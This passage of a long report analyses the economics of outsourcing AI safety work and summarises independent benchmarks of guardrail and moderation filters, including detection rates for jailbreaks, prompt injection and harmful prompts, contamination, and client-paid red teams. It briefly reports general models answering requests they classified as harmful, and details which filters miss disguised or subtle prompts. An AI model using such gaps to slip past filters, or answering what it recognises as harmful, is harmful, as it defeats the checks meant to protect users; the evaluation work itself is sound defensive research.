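A contract that pays for results can make matters worse if it measures only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the example of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers paid this way will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

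In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured one, t₂. Pay is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance, and how hard the worker finds the job depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. If α is above zero, moving an hour from t₁ to t₂ raises pay without making the job harder, so t₁ falls to zero. If α is zero, the worker doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow instructions. They conclude that fixed pay is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the worker doesn't mind bearing financial risk. Their example is a builder whose client can easily check the completion date but not the attention to detail.

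The prediction depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that people will put in some effort without a bonus, since otherwise fixed pay would produce nothing. The second is that the tasks compete for attention. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured one encourages both. For example, engineers who improve how well a classifier processes language in general may well catch more of the harms that nobody tests for. For human reviewers on a tight quota, the tasks do compete, because any time they spend on context slows them down.

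Holmstrom and Milgrom also compare employees with independent contractors. In their model, a contractor owns the assets used in the work and keeps their long-term value, while an employee's efforts build up the employer's assets. Contractors therefore need strong performance pay, because otherwise they would put too much effort into their own assets, while employees should get fixed pay. Contracting works better when performance is easy to measure, and employment when measurement is poor or the worker strongly dislikes risk. The paper cites studies of electronics companies, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. That supports the model's account of how companies choose, but it doesn't show that those companies sold more.

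Asset ownership may be the most useful part of the theory for safety work. A guardrail vendor owns its classifier and has good reason to improve it, but the client's understanding of its own users and failures belongs to the client. The vendor earns nothing by explaining to a pharmacy's engineers why their chatbot keeps mishandling questions about overdoses, unless the contract pays for it or the vendor hopes to win more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about independent sales agents, who spend no time on tasks that benefit only the manufacturer.

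Economic theory can justify outsourcing some safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Platforms do something similar when they send high-volume review under settled rules to outside firms and keep rare, serious cases for employees. The theory favours this division as long as the measured work is separable. It gives little support to paying a vendor by the item to review conversations where the danger lies in the context.

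### Savings the contract does not forbid

Even without a bonus, a contractor can profit by spending less. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a private firm. Whoever runs the service can look for ways to improve quality or to cut costs, though the cost cuts also lower quality. The contract can't specify all of these changes in advance because nobody can list every situation that will arise. The choice between the two arrangements matters because a contractor can make a cost cut that the contract doesn't cover without asking, whereas an employee needs the employer's approval.

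Let e be the effort that goes into cutting costs, measured in dollars, c(e) the saving and b(e) the resulting loss of quality. The contractor maximises c(e) − e, so it keeps cutting until one more dollar of effort saves only one more dollar:

c′(e) = 1.

For everyone together, the right place to stop is where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1,

which comes sooner. The contractor goes too far because somebody else bears b(e).

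An employee bargains with the employer over the net gain, which is the savings minus the damage, c(e) − b(e), and so takes the damage into account. But the employee receives only a fraction λ/2 of that gain, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the employee is to replace. Employees therefore put too little effort into finding savings, even harmless ones.

Suppose a moderation contractor on a fixed fee can save $4 per hour of review by cutting language specialists, at a cost of $1 in management effort. The remaining reviewers miss threats and remove innocent posts in languages they barely understand, which does $6 of harm that nobody measures. The contractor makes the cut because it gains $4 − $1 = $3, but the net effect on everyone, including the contractor, is $4 − $1 − $6 = −$3. An in-house manager who keeps a quarter of the saving would receive only $1 for $1 of effort, and so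 has no reason to make the cut. With 100 reviewers each working 2,000 hours a year, the contractor would gain $600,000 a year, while the net loss to everyone, including the contractor, would be $600,000.

Changing only the amount of harm shows how much the result depends on it.

| Unmeasured harm per hour | Contractor's gain | In-house manager's gain | Total effect if the cut goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
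| $0 | $3 | $0 | +$3 |
| $2 | $3 | $0 | +$1 |
| $6 | $3 | $0 | −$3 |

The contractor makes the cut in every row. This is the right decision in the top two rows, where the in-house manager passes up a worthwhile saving. Hart and colleagues assume that harm never exceeds the saving, so they set aside the $6 case, though they say it is easy to analyse. In that case, their in-house manager would also have a stronger reason to leave the specialists alone, because the manager and the employer would be bargaining over $4 − $6 = −$2, and the employer would refuse.

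That refusal depends on an employer who cares about the harm. Hart and colleagues begin by assuming a government that acts for the public, but a deployer is a business. If users bear $5 of the $6 in harm, the deployer loses only $1 from a cut that saves $4, and it may approve the cut in-house as readily as a contractor would make it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation, regulation and more useful products as commercial reasons for AI companies to do safety research. Reputation and regulation are likely to be much stronger incentives to prevent harms that somebody notices. In-house work therefore has an advantage only if the company would act on what its own staff can see.

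The prison cases in the paper show how a contractor can follow the wording of a contract and still defeat its purpose. ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey, found that its contract's staffing rules allowed it to hire former warehouse guards. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the government agency that hired it did not do all it could to enforce them. A riot broke out in 1995. A moderation contract that asks for "native speakers" could fail in the same way if the vendor hires reviewers who speak the language but don't know the local slang for a lynching.

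A Tennessee state evaluation rated one private and two public prisons as very high quality. But the private prison had reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at the public ones. Differences in reporting may explain some of the gap, and Hart and colleagues state that no systematic evidence existed. Still, the case is a reason to be cautious about relying on an overall rating.

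Their model favours contractors for rubbish collection, where cost cutting does little damage, and for weapons, where the buyer can test performance and innovation matters a great deal. It favours in-house work when the damage from cost cutting is large and quality improvements are unimportant, or when employees have good incentives to make them. They make a separate argument about foreign policy, where governments change course so often that a contractor could demand more money at every change. A platform that rewrites its rules each week during an election would face a similar problem.

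### Testers whom the client pays

A company usually chooses and pays the red team or auditor that tests it. If a harsh report makes the company less likely to return, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a repeat contract would bring the tester $100,000 in profit, and a harsh report lowers the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%. Reporting honestly then costs the tester $30,000 on average. If outsiders discover one lenient report in 20, leniency is more profitable unless discovery would cost the tester more than $600,000.

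The closest work in the credence-goods literature concerns financial advisers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe models in which product providers pay commissions to customers' advisers. They also cite a study of life insurance agents in India, who recommended suitable products as little as 5% of the time and commonly favoured products with higher commissions. A red team paid a fee differs somewhat from an adviser paid on commission, but in both cases the person who relies on the advice may not be the one who pays for it.

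How far this argument applies depends on why the client wants the report. A lenient tester may greatly help a company that needs a document for a regulator or a large customer, but it doesn't help one looking for faults to fix before launch. A tester that also sells a guardrail has an incentive to find faults the guardrail could fix, which can conflict with its incentive to please the client. Economists have run experiments on auditors to test the effect of who pays them.

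The pressure should weaken if a third party chooses the tester, if the fee is fixed whatever the result, or if someone else retests a random sample of systems. Each of these arrangements costs money or takes control away from the client, so a client that wants a favourable report has little reason to volunteer for them.

### Why a specialist vendor may do better

The first argument for vendors is expertise. Few companies need a full-time expert on the slang of a particular extremist movement, but a vendor with 50 clients may be able to keep one busy. Specialists also see more failures in a month than a single client's staff might see in years, and should get better with practice.

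Hart and colleagues give a second reason, which is that contractors have stronger incentives to improve quality than employees do. People who cite their warning about cost cutting often leave this out. Suppose a better way of spotting suicidal users is worth $8 an hour to the client, after running costs, and takes $3 an hour of effort to develop. A contractor that splits the $8 equally with the client receives $4 and gains $1. An employee who receives a quarter gets $2 and loses $1. Only the contractor would develop it, although the combined gain would be $5 in either case. In the model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. The client must still recognise the improvement to pay for it, so the problem of invisible quality returns.

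Fixed costs favour vendors too. If a good set of labelled examples and a classifier cost $2 million a year to maintain, a company working alone pays all of it, while 100 clients sharing a vendor pay $20,000 each. This saves money only where the clients need much the same thing. Spam and stolen card numbers look much the same on almost every platform, but a message that is a joke between players in a war game may be a threat on a dating app.

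A vendor that serves many companies may also recognise the same abuser on several of them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an abuser who sends a harmful message to each of three services, and that the vendor uses the earlier filter, with 95% detection and a 2% false positive rate. A single flag is right only about 4.5% of the time, as before. If the vendor can link a person's accounts and sees flags on two services out of two, the chance that the person is an abuser is about 69%. With three out of three, it is about 99%.

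Those figures are too favorable because they are based on the filter's mistakes being independent, when a nurse's questions could trigger it on all three services. The vendor also needs permission to combine its clients' data and a way to tell that the accounts belong to one person. But the basic advantage is real, and no single client could reproduce it, however good its staff.

Small firms that would otherwise have no moderation have a simpler reason to buy it. Even the contractor that dismisses its language specialists may leave such a client safer than before. But if buying a filter makes the company confident enough to launch something it would otherwise have held back, users may face more harm in total.

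Reputation can also discourage bad work. Akerlof names guarantees, brands and licences as ways in which markets cope with hidden quality. Customers can punish a brand for bad work by no longer buying from it. Suppose the moderation contractor earns $5 an hour in ordinary profit and would lose two further years of the contract if the client discovered the missing specialists. It would risk $10 to gain $3 over the first year, so a chance of discovery above 30% should deter it. Reputation therefore protects clients who can detect bad work, trace it to the vendor and leave. It gives much less protection to a company whose workflow depends on the vendor's software, or one that will only hear about a failure from a journalist.

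### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

The older models barely cover how a client's own safety efforts change when its supplier does more. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this for one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build on it. The provider is a model maker, not a guardrail vendor, but the structure is similar because one supplier's safety work benefits many clients.

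The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access, the firms decide how much safety work to add, and finally they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the firm's own safety investment and n is the provider's. The term a covers costs that further safety training can't remove, while b sets how expensive the avoidable accidents are. The exponent β describes how quickly extra training data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data does.

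Every firm has a target level of safety, kₘ, at which one more unit of investment costs as much as it saves. It makes up whatever the provider leaves undone:

k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ).

If a firm's safety target is 100 and its provider contributes 40, the firm adds 60. If the provider contributes 70, the firm adds only 30 and the total stays at 100. If the provider contributes 120, the firm adds nothing and the total rises to 120. Tsoy finds that a provider's investment displaces the firm's, but never by enough to reduce the total.

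The provider's return on investing in safety grows with the number of firms it serves, which supports the vendors' point about fixed costs. The provider may still invest too little, because it must bargain for its fee and captures only part of the benefit. Competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals. But fiercer competition shrinks profits and can lower total safety investment.

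In this model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, though a very strict one could lead firms to give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. This result probably depends on whether firms can see what the provider has done. Where they can't, making the provider pay for accidents could matter much more, as the work on credence goods suggests.

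Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. The model assumes that firms are alike, that the technology doesn't let any of them drive out the others, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Its main measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers from accidents, though an appendix adds it. Its most reassuring result needs the most caution because the model treats investment as a quantity of training data, which a firm can increase again as soon as its supplier does less. The model doesn't account for the years a company may need to replace dismissed staff who understood its failures, or for the company's inability to judge the supplier's work in the meantime.

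### What evidence could refute these arguments

All of these models are internally consistent, so only evidence can show which of them describes the trade in AI safety. They make different predictions about things that researchers can observe:

- If clients cannot judge quality, a filter's price and sales should have little to do with how well it performs in independent tests. Akerlof's argument would lose most of its force if better filters regularly sold for more or won more customers.
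- If effort follows measurement, products should do well on published benchmarks and contract targets but noticeably worse on fresh tests of equal difficulty. Similar scores on both would count against Holmstrom and Milgrom's account.
- After a company outsources moderation, savings should appear where the contract is vague, such as training, language skills and time per case. Hart and colleagues' warning would be wrong for this industry if contractors maintained these as well as in-house teams do. The history of moderation contracts offers the longest test.
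- Testers whom the client chooses and pays should report fewer faults than testers whom a third party assigns to the same system. If the reports match, the pressure to please is weaker than the argument supposes.
- If vendors' skill and wider view matter, small firms that buy protection should have fewer serious incidents than similar firms that don't, and vendors with many clients should catch repeat abusers sooner. A finding of no difference would undermine the best part of the vendors' case.
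- Tsoy's model implies that clients will cut their own safety work when suppliers do more, without any fall in total protection. Lower protection after the purchase would contradict it. So would companies that lose a supplier and then find that they can no longer do the work themselves.

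## Independent tests of guardrails and moderation services

Several of those predictions depend on how well filters perform in tests that their sellers don't run. Few outsiders had run such tests before 2025. When researchers linked to the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French nonprofit, looked for public, independent guardrail benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), they found only GuardBench, which mostly covered filters from IBM and Meta. They built their own, and other groups have since tested filters on hate speech, the rules of particular industries and prompts that no developer could have seen before.

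### The first BELLS test, in early 2025

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised products with six general models. The products were Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. The general models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were given a few lines of instructions to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

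The benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts, of which a third were harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. It also had more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The main score left out the borderline prompts and combined three rates:

score = ¼ × detection of plain harmful prompts + ¼ × detection of harmful jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

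On this formula a filter that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing.

| System | Type | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
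| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own summary table seems to have the two detection columns the wrong way round. They match its breakdown by type of harm only when swapped, as here. The scores are the same either way.)

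All six general models scored higher than all five products, although the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo, the best product, was much smaller than the margin of error. NeMo was a general model, GPT-3.5, with more elaborate instructions. LLM Guard caught four out of five jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests in plain language, so it was apparently responding mostly to the disguise and very little to the request underneath.

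This was a hard test for LLM Guard and Prompt Guard because they were built to detect jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a filter in real use has to handle every kind of misuse. The results are a good warning to buyers who think one product covers everything, but they aren't strong evidence that these products are bad at detecting jailbreaks. The comparison had other weaknesses. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, which may have slightly helped its own score as a filter. The test included only 30 harmful prompts for each type of harm, and it covered single user messages without the chatbot's answers.

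The general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. A client could therefore have stopped many bad answers by also asking the same model whether the request was harmful. This check competes with guardrail vendors' products and requires only an extra line of instructions and the price of another model call.

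The companies have since replaced all of these general models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### BELLS-O, in 2026

The follow-up, BELLS-O, tested newer systems and also measured their speed and price. The figures here come from the full paper, which covers 33 systems from 17 developers. An early abstract by Waibl and colleagues covered 28 systems from 17 providers. The UK AI Security Institute awarded the work a grant, and none of the three authors works for a guardrail vendor.

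To test input filters, the researchers assembled 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of 11 types of harm and 300 harmless ones. They wrote about 30% of the harmful prompts themselves, took about 40% from public datasets and generated the rest with a model that would comply with harmful requests. To test output filters, they used 1,300 pairs of requests and answers. They ran each of these tests five times. They gave all the general models the same one-line question and tested each specialised product only on the main job it was made for.

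Using a model to generate test prompts may have inflated a related model's score in an evaluation by Waibl and colleagues. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful prompts, far more than its rivals. Another Mistral model had written the generated prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was responding to that model's style. After they had a model from outside the test reword those prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

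The table shows ten of the 24 systems tested on input prompts. Costs are for 1,000 prompts, processed one at a time.

| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Self-harm prompts caught | False positive rate | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | Specialised | 94.9% | 91% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 93.5% | 93% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
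| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | General | 92.9% | 96% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 91% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | General | 89.5% | 67% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | Specialised | 74.1% | 87% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | General | 74.0% | 53% | 0.0% | Not timed | Not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Specialised | 70.4% | 64% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
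| Azure's text filter (Microsoft) | Specialised | 52.9% | 90% | 1.7% | Not timed | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Specialised | 18.3% | 36% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

The first three rows are statistically tied on detection. On output filtering, five systems tied for the lead, with detection rates between 94.3% and 96.1%, and two of the five were specialised. The median specialised system was about five times as fast as the median general one. For a buyer, though, the spread within the specialised group matters more than the average difference between the two groups, because a company buying a guardrail could have ended up with one that caught 95% of harmful prompts or one that caught 18%.

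Some of the low scores come from narrow products. Azure's filter caught 90% of hate speech and 93% of sexual content but only 7% of prompts about hacking, probably because Microsoft built it for a shorter list of harms. The researchers ran it only once, so its figures are rougher. That coverage might be enough for a social network, but a bank that hadn't checked the results by type of harm would discover the gap in hacking prompts too late.

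The self-harm column matters most to the pharmacy chain. GPT-5.2 caught two-thirds of the self-harm prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about half, but each figure comes from only 100 prompts and could be off by about nine percentage points. The same models caught 95% and 87% of the chatbot's answers to such prompts. One possible reason is that a question from a suicidal person looks like a call for help, whereas an answer that gives a lethal dose is plainly harmful. If so, the pharmacy should filter answers even if it already filters questions, and it shouldn't choose a filter by its overall score.

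The full paper omits the early abstract's claim that specialised filters cost about a tenth as much as general models. For filters the researchers ran themselves, processing prompts in large batches on a cheaper machine cut the cost per prompt by a median factor of 26. Large platforms can get those savings, but a small business that reserves a machine for a small number of messages mostly pays for idle time.

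The results on jailbreaks were very different. All five specialised detectors wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests that the researchers had disguised as jailbreaks. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for these detectors and 14.2% for general models. The general models also had a higher median detection rate on three of the four sets of jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%.

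It's debatable how much those false alarms matter. Customers rarely disguise a question about opening hours as a jailbreak, so a client could reasonably accept a detector that blocks any prompt disguised this way, provided the model itself refuses harmful requests made openly. But Lakera Guard's default policy also flagged about 61 of 300 plain everyday requests, and this argument doesn't justify those false alarms.

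Specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. PIGuard, a free detector from academic researchers, caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with 14.4% false alarms. No general model caught more than 69.2%. But the testers had asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, and an injected instruction often doesn't look harmful, so a better question might have narrowed the gap.

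The 2025 finding against specialised products no longer holds for ordinary moderation, where the best specialised products match the best general models and respond faster. It mostly still holds for jailbreaks, and it never really applied to prompt injection, which the first BELLS test didn't cover separately. The leading filters of 2026 weren't in that test, and Llama Guard 4, which trailed the general models in it, still missed about 30% of harmful prompts in 2026, so the newer results don't show that the 2025 products caught up. The researchers had also stopped penalising jailbreak detectors for missing plain requests.

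Paying for a newer general model may not help much either. In most of the pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms about jailbreaks but didn't catch more actual jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of them, slightly less than GPT-5.2.

### What moderation services miss and wrongly remove

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examines hate speech much more closely than the BELLS tests, which treat it as one type of harm among many. The researchers sent over five million queries to five moderation APIs between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API, and Perspective API from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google.

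Their first experiment measured errors on four public datasets and for eight groups of people. The table shows two of them, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments with explicit hate. SBIC contains real posts in which the hate is often implicit, such as stereotypes and jokes without slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
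|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed implicit hate more often than explicit hate. On a third dataset, of short posts with explicit hate, even the best service flagged 41% of the harmless posts. On the fourth, which is largely machine-written implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements.

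The services were most accurate on texts about women. They tended to flag harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they often missed hate against disabled people. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. Microsoft's did no better than chance at separating hateful from harmless machine-written statements about LGBTQIA+ people.

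In the other two experiments, the researchers looked for the cause. In one, they swapped the name of one group for another in neutral sentences and checked whether the score changed. In the other, they estimated how much each word contributed to the score. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. This shortcut can produce both kinds of error. The services can penalise people who argue against hate speech, or who use a reclaimed slur about themselves, because their posts contain such words, and can miss coded hate that avoids them.

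A platform could avoid some of these errors by choosing a better threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the machine-written hate while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless statements. Its scores separated the two fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught much more. The audit therefore recommends that providers give better guidance on thresholds. Jigsaw says clients shouldn't fully automate moderation and should keep people involved to catch mistakes. This advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow for small websites that buy moderation because they have no moderators.

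Price was a poor guide to quality. Google's service cost five times as much per character as Amazon's and raised far more false alarms, while OpenAI's, one of the two better services overall, was free. The top specialised filter in BELLS-O was also free to download. This fits Akerlof's argument that price stops tracking quality when buyers can't judge it. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is only a few products and companies such as OpenAI have reasons to give filters away to people who use their models.

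The audit has some limitations. Roughly half of its data were hateful, unlike normal website traffic. Because the services categorize hate speech differently, the researchers used the highest score among the categories that seemed to fit, which may have added false alarms for some services. The first two experiments gave consistent results when the researchers repeated them in summer 2024, but all the measurements are from that year, and the providers may have changed their models since.

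### One filter in several industries

Businesses other than social networks may care more about fraud or exam cheating than about slurs. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such businesses. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including company codes of conduct, bar association guidance and financial regulators' reports, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it.

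They tested 19 guardrails. The table gives the detection rates of six of them in seven areas.

| Area | Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | WildGuard (Allen AI) | Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | OpenAI's newer moderation API | Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 82% | 85% | 55% | 28% | 15% | 13% |
| Human resources | 89% | 72% | 24% | 43% | 6% | 3% |
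| Finance | 86% | 77% | 61% | 53% | 9% | 0% |
| Law | 74% | 64% | 66% | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| Education | 84% | 65% | 23% | 44% | 4% | 2% |
| Computer code | 55% | 50% | 29% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity | 90% | 86% | 76% | 80% | 47% | 2% |

The filters from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft did badly almost everywhere outside cybersecurity, and these are the suppliers an ordinary business is most likely to have an account with already. The scores near zero mainly reflect the filters' scope, since a filter for violence and sexual content isn't designed to detect insider trading. But a bank could easily assume that a product called "content safety" covers the content it worries about. Amazon's result is harder to judge because clients can add their own banned topics.

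Even the best filter, IBM's Granite Guardian, was much more precise in some domains than in others. Kang and colleagues report a combined measure of detection and precision, which allows a rough estimate of the filter's precision. About 5% of what it flagged in finance was harmless, compared with well over a third in messaging apps. The researchers suspect that IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, trained the filter largely on formal, regulated material.

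Newer versions weren't always better. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, the share of violations caught fell from 83% to 61% in finance and from 53% to 4% on examples based on the EU's AI Act, but rose from 36% to 55% on messaging apps. Meta may have had good reasons to change what the filter covers, but a bank that updated without testing would have lost protection without knowing it.

This benchmark is less independent than the others. Two of its authors list an affiliation with Virtue AI, which makes a guardrail called VirtueGuard. CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the documentation for its testing software, lists VirtueGuard among the filters the software can run. Kang and colleagues didn't include VirtueGuard in the 19 guardrails they tested, so they didn't rank their own product first. But they showed large gaps in competing products, which is useful to a company that hopes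 to fill them. The link doesn't make the numbers wrong, and WildGuard and Granite Guardian also did well in BELLS-O, while OpenAI's and Microsoft's filters did poorly there. The main scientific weakness is probably that language models wrote the examples, some of which may technically break a corporate code in ways that no compliance officer would want a chatbot to block.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

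Developers can train filters on the same public datasets that researchers later use to test them. If a system's training data include the test questions or close copies, a problem called contamination, the system can score well by recognising them. This can happen by accident, because people often copy public benchmarks into other datasets.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts for all nine models with published figures for both sets. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. One of IBM's models had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

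Some of these drops in accuracy are misleadingly large. The public set seems to contain about 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has only ten. A filter that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51% to 25%, but Young's totals imply that the share of harmful prompts it caught barely changed, from about 22% on the public set to 19% on the new one. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's share fell sharply, from about 91% to 29%.

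Young suggests contamination as an explanation but says the experiment can't prove it. The new prompts were also framed differently from the old ones. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas the new ones often put a dubious request in a respectable professional setting. In one example, a person claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the company's vendor database, which an honest supplier might also ask. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a client may not care if a filter lets this message through.

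BELLS-O offers a rough check. At most 40% of its harmful prompts came from public datasets, and Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts overall. Even if it caught every public one, it must have caught at least (94.9 − 40) ÷ 60, or about 91%, of those the researchers wrote or generated themselves. That figure counts the filter's "controversial" verdicts as harmful. Without them the minimum is about 70%, which is still far above 29%. Qwen3Guard can therefore recognise new prompts when the harm is plain, and its results probably dropped in Young's test mostly because the new prompts were subtler. Contamination may have added to the drop, but nobody has measured by how much.

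One prediction from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work is that products will do noticeably worse on fresh tests of equal difficulty. Young's test was fresh but harder, so it doesn't settle whether this prediction is right. A better experiment would have the same people write two matched sets of prompts, publish one, and test new versions of the filters on both a year later.

Researchers have to decide whether to share their test data. Mariaccia and colleagues kept most of the first BELLS prompts private, partly to stop developers from training on them, but this also makes the results harder for others to check. The BELLS-O team shares its datasets with people who request access, so other researchers can examine them. However, a high score from a filter trained after the release will mean less, because its developer may have trained it on those datasets.

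### From a leaderboard to a client's own users

Qwen3Guard's false positive rate of 0.0% in BELLS-O is based on only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. For the chatbot in the earlier example, which receives a million messages a day, that would mean almost 13,000 false alarms daily. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. A client can pull 3,000 messages from its own logs in minutes, but labeling them at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

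The real rate is also probably worse than the sample suggests, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts and chose only clearly harmless ones. The pharmacy's customers routinely ask about overdoses, addiction and drug interactions. No published test used a random sample of a client's live traffic, so we can't tell from them how often a filter would interrupt these customers.

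Vendors can also fairly object that outsiders mostly test products with their default settings. Settings make a large difference. Qwen3Guard's detection rate in BELLS-O falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if "controversial" verdicts don't count as detections. Longer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. In Young's test, ShieldGemma 2B scored between 49% and 69% depending only on the template around each prompt. An experienced vendor that tunes its filter to a client's users might do much better than its published score, but the client needs some way to confirm this other than a public benchmark.

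Tests with fixed prompts are even less useful for predicting how guardrails will perform against people who keep trying to get past them. BELLS-O didn't include AI agents or attacks spread over several messages. Kang and colleagues found that all the guardrails they tested remained vulnerable to deliberate attack.

Contracts also limit the evidence. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so that study covers only models that anyone can download. Before publishing the results, Young notified organisations that deploy the tested models. The BELLS-O team tested several commercial services, but a company that wants to run the same tests on its own messages must ask CeSIA about a licence, because the software is free only for non-commercial use. CeSIA's public leaderboard gives detection, false alarms, delay and cost equal weight unless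 the visitor changes the settings, so speed and low cost can offset missed harm in a filter's ranking. A pharmacy would want to change those weights before using the ranking.

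## Experiments and records on assessors paid by those they assess

The BELLS-O researchers had a grant from a government institute, so no vendor could cut off their income after a bad score. Most red teams and auditors are paid by the company they examine. Economic theory predicts they will be lenient, and researchers have looked for that leniency in pollution auditing, bond rating and vehicle inspection. The pollution study is the most useful because it was a randomised trial that also tested a remedy.

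### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

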